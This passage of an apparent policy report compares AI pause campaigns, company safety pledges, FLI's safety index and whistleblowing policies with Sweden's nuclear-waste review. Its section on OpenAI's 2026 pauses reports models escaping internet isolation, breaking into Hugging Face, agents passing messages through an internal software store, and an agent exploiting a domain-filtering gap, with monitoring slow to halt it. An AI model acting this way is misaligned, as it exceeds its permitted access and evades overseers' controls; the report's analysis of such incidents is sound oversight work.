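RSPs appeared six months after the Future of Life Institute's letter called for a pause, but they had at least one other origin. METR's staff were testing models for dangerous abilities before the letter was published, and a company that runs such tests soon has to decide what to do if a model fails. The people who designed the policies already shared many of the campaigners' fears. No clause in the policies is as easy to trace to a campaigner as Oakland's omission of the word "riot".

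The campaign probably had more effect on how supporters promoted the policies. METR's proposal called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which makes sense only if somebody is asking for a moratorium. Leahy and Gabe complained that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was using RSPs to portray the moratorium as the most extreme position. Mathiesen had warned prison abolitionists that officials could dismiss a demand by calling it unrealistic or by treating it as something they were already doing. An AI company with an RSP could do both by saying that a general halt would never happen and that it had already promised to pause. This was legitimation rather than co-optation, because the campaigners had not joined or given up anything.

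Campos and Karnofsky had also disagreed about how RSPs would affect the law. Campos expected companies to push governments towards weak laws, and Karnofsky expected company policies to become a minimum for the law to build on. California's frontier AI law of 2025 gives each of them some support. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which had been voluntary. But each company largely decides what its framework contains, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

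### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy and dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever its protections fell short. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic will carry out whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

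Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also said that its test results were often unclear near a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could reach the highest levels of security without help.

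These are serious reasons, and the first is close to Karnofsky's 2023 argument against a partial pause. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in September 2023. The promise was easy to keep then because its models were well below the thresholds. By 2026 they were much closer, and Anthropic gave the promise up when keeping it might soon have required a large sacrifice. That is roughly what Hubinger's critic had predicted, although Anthropic changed the policy openly rather than quietly reinterpreting it.

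Chris Painter, METR's policy director, welcomed the plan to report more, but thought the change showed that methods for measuring and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without clear thresholds for action, the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would cause alarm. A deployer could answer that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is worth little, and that the public may learn more from the reports than it did from the promise. The revision was useful to pause campaigners in one way, because Anthropic had now said in writing that it would not stop alone, which is a strong argument for asking governments to impose a pause.

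The Future of Life Institute found in its July 2026 index that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. When one company drops a pledge because its rivals have not made the same one, those rivals have less reason to keep their own pledges.

### Pausing only if everyone pauses

In August 2026, when OpenAI slowed some of its training, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A month later, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, and within days Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development should slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic,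 OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

The companies' proposals depended on rivals, governments or both. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman told his staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with other laboratories, though they might not agree. Amodei asked for a waiver from American antitrust law, under which an agreement between competitors to slow down can be illegal. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, pointed out that in Europe there is nobody to ask for such a waiver. A commenter had already raised the antitrust problem during the 2023 dispute.

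Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying by itself. OpenAI has said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop", and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it promised concrete proposals on pacing soon.

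The table compares the kinds of pause that campaigners and companies have proposed.

| Proposal | What would start the pause | Who would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | The call itself | Every laboratory |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A model crossing a threshold before protections are ready | Anthropic, whatever its rivals do |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic judging the risk serious while it is in the lead | Anthropic |
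| Amodei, December 2026 | A global agreement that inspectors can verify | Every laboratory, including China's |

With this condition, Amodei returns to something like the campaigners' general halt, but Anthropic cannot meet the condition by itself. He may be sincere, because a company that fears falling behind can prefer a joint pause to both racing and stopping alone. Anthropic also gives up nothing until governments agree. President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes", shortly after he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to share information about AI dangers. Experts and former government evaluators thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

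Outsiders can judge a conditional offer partly by whether the company tries to bring about the condition. Paying for research on verification would be a good sign, and so would asking Congress for the antitrust waiver in a bill that also binds the company. Huamani and Chan noted that the companies could in theory slow down at any time without a waiver. OpenAI had already done so in August and did so again in September.

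### What made OpenAI stop

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and restarted them one task at a time.

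On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The company slowed Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

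On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company said the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra prompted its decision. It estimated the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Astra was on the market by 11 September.

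A shorter but wider halt began with a training task on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of domain names, the system that matches web addresses to computers, and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption had failed. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

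OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the company's fullest account. A Japanese summary of it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and describes how the alarm worked. The monitoring system detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run did not stop for two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the work if they could not dismiss its most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the delay after an order, but most of the September delay seems to have come before anyone gave one.

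Specific technical failures or test results triggered these pauses, not campaigners. Each pause covered the work that the failure or result had made doubtful, and ended or narrowed as OpenAI fixed the problem. The protesters outside OpenAI's office on 20 October wanted a pause until the public and Congress had set limits. By then, training had been running again for almost three weeks.

Outside pressure may still have made OpenAI act sooner and tell the public more readily. Siddiqui linked Altman's interest in a joint pause to resignations, warnings by former researchers and the security disclosures. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the companies to slow down. OpenAI made the September announcement hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on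 federal websites. It therefore had an obvious reason to look careful, but it would have needed to close the gap in its filtering anyway.

OpenAI's written policy contributed to the August slowdown because it already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Any influence campaigners had on that rule in 2023 was indirect. The policy was less useful for the other halts. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, and its agents had used an internal software store to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Campos had objected in 2023 that company thresholds would miss dangers nobody had listed, and this was one of them. OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than its framework.

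### Which parts of the promise lasted

Anthropic's promise to stop unilaterally lasted about two and a half years. Axon's promise not to sell face matching lasted more than six, although its ethics board collapsed during that time. The difference is probably that Axon could sell body cameras without face matching, while an AI company that stops training may fall behind a rival within months. The tests, security measures and risk reports in the AI companies' policies have lasted better, and they also protect the companies from theft and lawsuits.

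A deployer can still learn from OpenAI's September pause how to write a better condition. It is hard to establish that a model is "too dangerous", and the people who must decide have strong reasons to say no. A better condition is that the model has reached the internet when the safety case assumed it could not. A monitoring system can detect this, and staff can agree beforehand to stop work if it happens. Campaigners could usefully press companies to publish such assumptions, because outsiders can check whether one has failed without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

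A company can delete even a well-written condition from its policy. OpenAI said in September that it expected to "hit pause" again, and it will decide for itself when to do so and when to resume. In 2025, one commenter on Hubinger's argument thought Hubinger had been wrong about voluntary RSPs, but that RSPs imposed through international regulation might be roughly what he had described. The AEC's rule on reactor cooling was also imposed by regulation. A utility whose calculations went above 2,200°F had to run its reactor at lower power, and it could not raise the limit just because a competitor was selling more electricity.

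## Pause campaigners as outside auditors of AI companies

Anyone can check whether a company is keeping a promise it hasn't withdrawn. Campaigners who want the most advanced AI stopped have started doing this, and they can do it without joining a company's board or agreeing that its promises are good enough. A campaigner may think a safety report is a weak answer to the risk of human extinction and still point out that the company promised to publish one and didn't. Unlike professional auditors, these campaigners have no right to see a company's records.

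### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement against superintelligence, has graded AI companies in an index since December 2024. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

FLI's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, each covering one practice, such as whether outside experts tested a company's main model before release. They draw on company documents, press reports, test results and a survey sent to the companies. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

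The evidence then goes to outside reviewers. In 2026 there were seven, all AI researchers or governance specialists. They grade the domains they know about from A+ to F, using written descriptions of what each grade requires, and decide how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converts the grades to numbers, with an A as 4.0 and an F as zero, then averages them within each domain and averages the six domains.

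The table shows the results, which companies answered the survey, and which had a public whistleblowing policy by the fourth edition.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Survey, July 2025 | Survey, December 2025 | Survey, July 2026 | Public whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | No | Yes | Yes | In part |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
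| Meta | D+ (1.32) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Not graded | No | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | Not graded | No | No |

The survey has about 35 questions on practices that companies rarely disclose, such as how they pay outside testers and how they check models that only their own staff use. FLI publishes the answers in full. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in July 2026.

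In July 2026 the five companies that answered also had the five highest grades. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a grade directly. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, and when FLI scores the quality of a whistleblowing policy, it gives zero for anything it has no information about. Disclosure is also one of FLI's goals, but because a company can improve its grade somewhat by disclosing more without changing what it does, a better grade does not always mean a safer company.

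FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It does not grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they disclose too little about it. Its reviewers are in a similar position to the critic without access in the earlier worked example. Their low marks for missing documents are fairly reliable, since anyone can confirm that a document isn't there, but their good marks are weaker evidence because they depend on the company's own account.

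### Whistleblowing policies, 2025 to 2026

A whistleblowing policy explains how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, who will investigate, and how the company will protect them from retaliation. It matters in AI because staff may be the only people who see a model misbehave before its release. The demand that companies publish these policies is easy to track across editions of the index because anyone can check whether a company has posted the document.

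As of July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that it had done so after a scandal. A year earlier, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied trying to stop such reports and published its policy in October 2024. FLI told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match it.

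The same month, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that helps insiders report risks, began a separate campaign for AI companies to publish their policies. AIWI wants safer reporting rather than a halt, so this report counts it as a reformer. It helped FLI assess the policies and cited the index in its own appeal, *AI Companies*.

That autumn the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked any company with a private policy why it kept it private. Anthropic replied that it expected to share more "in the near future" (*FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey*, 2025). It published a policy on 18 December, sixteen days after the December edition came out.

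AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the company's whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its responsible scaling policy but not other misconduct, which Anthropic handles under unpublished policies. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. OpenAI updated its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the two companies' moves could put pressure on other AI companies.

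Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published a full policy by July 2026, although Meta told FLI that it was writing new procedures for reporting AI risks. Only one of the four companies had even partly complied within a year.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, praised Anthropic for acting without a scandal or direct pressure from a regulator. But California had passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, and the law took effect two weeks after Anthropic published its policy. The law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to publish a policy, but Anthropic had to settle its procedures by the time it took effect. OpenAI's example and AIWI's lobbying, some of it private, may also have helped.

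FLI probably contributed by getting Anthropic to put its intention in writing, in a document that FLI was going to publish. That may have brought the date forward. FLI asked Google DeepMind the same question, and the company described its policy in some detail but kept the document private. One company, which Koch declined to name, answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. This kind of pressure seems to work best on companies that are already inclined to agree.

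Publication made the policies easier to criticise. By July 2026 FLI was scoring them on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards. Anthropic got full marks for letting investigators and anonymous staff write to each other, but zero on the point about promising to acknowledge a report within a week. OpenAI's marks on these points were the reverse, so each company could fix a gap by copying the other. Based on its survey answers, Google scored 5.6 out of 10 overall, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. A private policy can evidently be as good as a public one, though people considering a job at the company cannot read it.

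A good policy may also fail to protect anyone. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired the researchers in October 2026. The company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and they disputed its account. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), AIWI's founder argued that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. An outsider can't tell from the published policy which side is right.

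### Whether the index influences companies

In July 2026, FLI's Max Tegmark said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the companies' participation showed they cared, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Participation has grown since the index began, but it is weak evidence that the index influences companies. The share of companies answering fell slightly between December 2025 and July 2026, from five of eight to five of nine, and xAI stopped answering. Answering questions is also much easier for a company than changing its plans. By FLI's own account, all four companies that weakened their promises to pause had filled in the survey. Tegmark may well know of discussions inside the companies that outsiders don't, but he also has an interest in the index looking effective. When a company changes a policy,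 it could settle the matter by saying whether the index prompted the change.

Axios raised a different problem. FLI has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its worries, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Reviewers who fear a catastrophe will probably grade more harshly than those who don't. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't compare the worried reviewers' grades with the others'. It could publish the grades without names to show how far the reviewers disagreed.

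The reviewers' beliefs should affect grades most in existential safety, where no company got more than a D+. A reviewer who thinks nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system will give every company a low grade whatever it does, so the grade reflects a general judgment more than a specific objection. Leaving that domain out would raise Anthropic's average by about a quarter of a point and wouldn't change the order of the top four companies. The panel's worries may explain some of the low grades, but they don't seem to explain the ranking.

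FLI also counts whether a company has endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. This criterion is harder to defend because most of the index compares a company with good practice or with its own promises, and no company had promised to support a prohibition. A company that tests carefully but disagrees with FLI about policy loses credit for the disagreement.

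The endorsement has little effect on the grades. It is one of ten indicators in a domain that counts for a sixth of the total score. If a reviewer weights the ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this one changes the overall score by about 0.07. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and Z.ai got the same D for information sharing as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud overall, so the signature could have decided which of them came fifth. FLI would lose very little information by dropping the indicator, and doing so would remove one of its critics' better arguments.

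Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral lets customers download and adapt its models, so customers can add whatever controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, since a company cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, which it had voluntarily committed to do at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024.

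The index can also help a company's reputation. FLI has ranked Anthropic first in each recent edition, and an opponent's praise carries extra weight. FLI limits this benefit by grading companies against fixed standards instead of against each other, so even the top-ranked company has only a C+.

### Google's late safety report

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to pause development of the most powerful AI, used the Seoul commitments more narrowly, to examine one release by one company.

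Google had signed the same commitments as Mistral, agreeing to assess the risks of its most advanced models before deploying them and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes what Google did when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model available at the time.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
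|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model free to the public as "experimental", with no information on safety tests |
| 3 April | Told a reporter that it had published no model card, or safety report, because the release was experimental |
| 9 April | Did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model |
| 16 April | Released essentially the same model as a "preview", with a model card that did not mention outside testers |
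| 28 April | Added to the card that outside testers had taken part, without naming them |

A longer report followed in June. On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Instead of calling for a pause, the signatories asked Google to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, to name the outside testers and say when they did their work, and to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. That definition would have closed the gap Google used in April, when it treated a model that anyone could open in a browser as an experiment.

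PauseAI was careful about how much it claimed. Because Google said it had tested the model internally before release, PauseAI said it had broken the "spirit" of the commitment to assess risks first. It accused Google of an explicit violation only for refusing to say whether governments had been involved.

Google denied breaking its commitments. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that a Google spokesperson also said the AI Security Institute and other outsiders test its models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". That answered the question Google had avoided in April, though Google still didn't name the other testers or give dates.

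The answer is the only result easily traced to the letter. Google had published the model card and the longer report months earlier, when journalists and AI governance experts were already criticising the delay. Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, together with a model card in November 2025. The letter may have encouraged that, but European law may have too. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August, and Google had signed a code of practice that requires a report on each model. In July 2026 FLI's reviewers still found Google's model cards somewhat less detailed than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

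Nolan points out that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. PauseAI had practical reasons to choose Google. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain had co-hosted the summit, so British parliamentarians had more standing to complain about Google than about Meta.

That is a sensible way to run a campaign, but it distorts the public's idea of which company is worst. FLI avoids this problem by asking the same questions about every company. PauseAI's method has the advantage of giving the company specific claims to check. Google can't tell from a grade of C what the reviewers disliked, but its lawyers can spend an afternoon checking a dated list of events against the text of a promise.

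### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

Protesters outside the companies' offices usually ask for much more than a missing document. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and delivered a letter asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI. His protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to begin another outside Google DeepMind in London. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

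Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there. His main demand, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026), was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each new version is better at making the next. Anthropic had itself acknowledged in June that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for people to lose control.

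Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them came true. Four depended on Anthropic or on governments, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026):

- Anthropic puts a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
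- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.

The others had nothing to do with Anthropic's conduct. They included a decision that his time would be better spent elsewhere and his health falling below limits he had set himself.

Anthropic could add the warning label on its own and keep operating. Callender also wanted the label to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid being shut down, and to mention the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's share prospectus already gave investors a similar warning, that AI could end humanity. A customer might reasonably ask why only investors got it. Seen this way, the demand, like PauseAI's letter, asks the company to be consistent with something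 it has already said.

However, the label would do little to make Anthropic's models safer. Someone who uses Claude to write a spreadsheet formula can't reduce the risk of extinction by reading a warning, and people tend to ignore labels that appear on everything. The label's main effect would be political, because millions of users would learn what the company thinks might happen. An outright opponent has good reason to want that, but Anthropic would lose customers over it and so has good reason to refuse. Anthropic might also worry about rewarding a protest that puts a life at risk. Callender had already said that if he won, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

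Anthropic could also meet the second condition, but it is not a safeguard or advice that engineers could use in running Anthropic's models. The company can only accept or reject it, and accepting it would make Anthropic mainly a lobbying organisation.

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Anthropic had met neither condition by 2 December, the tenth day of the strike. The company could have answered the label demand separately, for example by explaining why it thinks the warning belongs in the prospectus. That would not have satisfied Callender, but customers could have judged the company's reasoning for themselves.

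## Terms on which engagement has been productive

Callender and Anthropic had not agreed on how to handle his demands, so the company could ignore all of them, including the one it might usefully have answered. Other deployers and opponents have worked under terms set in advance by a law, a court or an agreement. Some of those terms made the exchange more useful, while others made little difference.

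An exchange is productive for a deployer if critics find defects and the deployer fixes them. It is productive for an outright opponent if the program does less harm and she remains free to oppose it. If a company fixes a pump after reading an opponent's report, both the company and the plant's neighbours benefit. But if the company showed her the files only after she promised not to talk to newspapers, she may have given up more than the repair was worth to her.

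The reactor intervenors and Oakland's privacy commissioners did much of their work unpaid, but for nineteen years Sweden paid environmental groups to scrutinise a nuclear waste repository they opposed.

### Sweden's nuclear waste repository

Sweden's reactor owners must dispose of their waste safely, and do so through a company called SKB. According to Nacka District Court (2018), SKB plans to seal about 12,000 tonnes of nuclear waste, mostly spent fuel, in 6,000 canisters and bury them about 470 metres deep in the bedrock at Forsmark, on the coast north of Stockholm. Each canister has a copper shell 50 millimetres thick around a cast-iron insert, and SKB will surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. The canister matters most, because once radioactive material escapes it, the clay and rock can only slow that material down.

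SKB learned early that it needed people's consent. Its staff told visiting British advisers that in the 1980s the industry had yet to learn that "you can't just turn up with a digger", according to nuclear-news' *UK’s Committee on Radioactive Waste Managemen (CoRWM) visit to Sweden’s radioactive waste* (2026). After angry protests, SKB asked municipalities across the country whether they wanted to find out how a repository might affect them, and eight said yes. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Under Sweden's Environmental Code, the government normally needs the local council's approval to allow a nuclear facility, so Östhammar could probably have stopped the project by voting no.

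Sweden's nuclear companies pay for waste disposal through fees to the Nuclear Waste Fund, which a government agency manages. Until 2004 the fund could pay only reactor owners, the state and municipalities. That year Sweden began a trial that let environmental groups receive money too. The government wanted them to put well-informed questions to SKB and hire experts they trusted, according to the environment ministry's memorandum *Långsiktig finansiering av kommuners och ideella föreningars medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2022). To qualify, a group needed at least 1,000 members and an elected board, and its income could not come mainly from business.

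The fund's rules allow at most 2.5 million kronor a year for one group and 3.5 million (roughly a third of a million US dollars) for all groups combined. The groups may have received less. Even if the fund had paid 3.5 million every year from 2005 to 2017, the total would have been about 45 million kronor, or 0.03% of the project's estimated cost of 150 billion.

One recipient was MKG, the Swedish NGO Office for Nuclear Waste Review, which had two or three staff in Gothenburg. Its members included the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation. MKG opposed SKB's copper canisters and wanted very deep boreholes examined as an alternative. Another recipient, Milkas, had the Swedish Anti-nuclear Movement among its founders. Both groups opposed this repository, but the spent fuel already existed and had to go somewhere. Opponents of police cameras can ask that nothing be used in their place, so the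 Swedish case may make cooperation look easier than it would be elsewhere.

### The dispute over copper

SKB expected the canisters to last because deep groundwater contains no oxygen, and copper corrodes very slowly without it. Independent researchers in Sweden and Finland doubted this, and MKG took up their argument, citing an eighteen-year field test in which copper had developed pits. SKB blamed oxygen that had leaked in. MKG replied that a mixture of copper and clay runs out of oxygen within weeks or months, so a leak could not explain the damage. It also wanted SKB to dig up another long-running experiment.

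SKB applied for its licences in 2011. The Land and Environment Court, part of Nacka District Court, had to advise the government, and in 2017 it held hearings in three towns. In January 2018 its six members agreed that the site, the rock, the clay and the environmental assessment were acceptable. They were not satisfied with the canister, and named five processes that might damage it more than SKB had allowed for:

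- Copper might corrode in water that contains no oxygen.
- Sulphide in the groundwater might eat pits into the copper.
- Sulphide might also crack copper that is under stress.
- Hydrogen might make the copper brittle.
- Radiation from the fuel might make the pitting, cracking and brittleness worse.

The judges started with the uncertainties that SKB's 900-page safety analysis already covered, then looked for others in the rest of the record, including what opposing parties had written and said at the hearings. They accepted some small additional uncertainties about the rock, but the five about the canister were together too large for them to conclude that the repository met the regulator's limit on risk. They also refused to count any research that SKB might do after approval.

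The court told SKB to supply more evidence, include any remaining uncertainty in its analysis and recalculate the total risk. It did not find that the canisters would fail. SKB conceded in *Two statements on the spent fuel repository* that it had not fully answered the court's questions about the copper, but still maintained in *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister* that corrosion would not affect long-term safety. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM), which reviews nuclear licences, was more favourable than the court.

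MKG's *The Swedish Environmental Court's no to the final repository* called the court's opinion a triumph for safety and the environment. According to the anti-nuclear site nonuclear.se, the opinion had in practice only delayed the industry by a year or more.

In 2019 SKB submitted a report on the five issues. SSM commissioned outside reviews of it, including one by Scully and Hicks (2019), in *SSM’s external experts’ reviews of SKB’s report on supplementary information*. The government approved the repository on 27 January 2022 and required SKB to get SSM's approval of a safety report before construction, again before trial operation and again before routine operation. The conservation society's chair, Johanna Sandahl, called the government's approval "a historic mistake", according to Salisbury CND's *Sweden, go-ahead for Dump*.

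Six environmental organisations then asked for a judicial review (Sveriges Domstolar, *Judgment in a case regarding judicial review*). The Supreme Administrative Court confirmed the government's decision in May 2023. In October 2024 the environmental court granted its own permit and let SKB start work even if someone appealed (Nacka tingsrätt 2024, in Swedish). The court later remarked that there had been strikingly few appeals (Nacka tingsrätt 2025).

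Work above ground began in January 2025. SSM was still reviewing the safety report that SKB needs before it can start tunnelling, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Sweden’s SKB awards early contract for repository construction*. SKB expects to open the repository in the mid-2030s and seal it around 2100.

### What the paid opponents changed

The approved repository still relies on copper canisters, the design its opponents objected to most, but they affected how much evidence SKB had to produce. The court demanded an extra report after hearing the critics. SSM was more favourable than the court, so it might not have made that report a condition of approval.

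The corrosion researchers deserve much of the credit, and they would have had their doubts with or without MKG's office. But somebody had to follow the project for years and put those doubts before a court. In *Yttrande från Naturskyddsföreningen, Jordens Vänner och Miljöorganisationernas kärnavfallsgranskning (MKG) över Miljödepartementets promemoria* (2022), the groups admitted that nuclear waste had never been high on environmental organisations' lists of priorities. Without the funding, they would probably have done much less. A government evaluation in 2008 found that the funding had improved the consultations, although the evaluators could not fully tell whether the groups had spent it as intended.

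The court's second condition was that somebody clarify who would be responsible for the repository after SKB sealed it. Sweden has since changed the law to give the state that responsibility. Östhammar, the municipality, had refused to accept it and could block the project, so it probably had more influence on this change than the paid groups did.

The groups continued to speak out while receiving the money. MKG opposed the government's approval even though public money paid for almost all its work. But until 2017 the fund paid only for work on spent fuel, so MKG could do little about other kinds of nuclear waste.

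The support was also easy to end. The fund's payments stopped in 2017, a year after the authorities published SKB's application and before the main hearing that autumn. The state budget replaced them with up to 2.5 million kronor that year and 3 million a year from 2018. In 2022 the environment ministry proposed restoring payments from the fund, but a new government dropped the proposal in its *Finansiering av kommuners medverkan i frågor om slutförvar* (2023). The government argued that the choice of site was settled, that the project had entered a more technical phase, and that the municipalities could keep the public informed.

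MKG closed its office on the last day of 2023, complaining that only the nuclear industry had opposed the funding (MKG 2023). That was nearly right, although the government's bill also lists a group called Kvalitativ kärnavfallsinformation among the objectors, and SSM wanted the groups' role defined first. Without the funding, the groups lost their paid staff just before SSM's detailed safety reviews, where expert critics might have had most to contribute. Local officials can explain a safety report to residents but have less reason to look for faults in it.

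### Eight terms

Opponents can influence a decision only before it is made. SKB had a strong reason to write its 2019 report because the government had not yet approved the repository. The open decision need not be about the whole program, though. Oakland had already approved its port surveillance center when critics began writing the rules, and the AEC kept licensing reactors while it reconsidered its cooling limits. A deployer should say which decision is still open and when it will be made.

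She also needs access to documents and the right to talk about them. The AEC's files showed that its own experts disagreed, which critics could not have proved from outside. Confidentiality rules kept some of BNFL's critics from passing on what they learned. A deployer can reduce this problem by listing in advance what must stay secret and why, and letting critics publish the rest.

Funding lets critics hire expertise that volunteers often lack. The reactor intervenors, for example, had very few technical people. Deployers can reasonably object to paying for their opponents' campaigns, and Sweden's Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, argued that such support should normally come from taxes. The government later worried that the industry would end up paying one side's legal costs. Sweden made the industry pay a compulsory fee and had a public agency distribute it, so SKB could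 not reward agreeable critics. A better version would also guarantee the funding until the last safety decision.

A written statement that taking part is not endorsement is easy to provide, but the evidence that it works is poor. Britain's waste committee wrote that its advice did not amount to approval of new reactors, but ministers still used the advice to support them. Such a statement helps a critic correct the record afterwards, and it might help more if the deployer had to print it wherever it mentioned the critic's participation.

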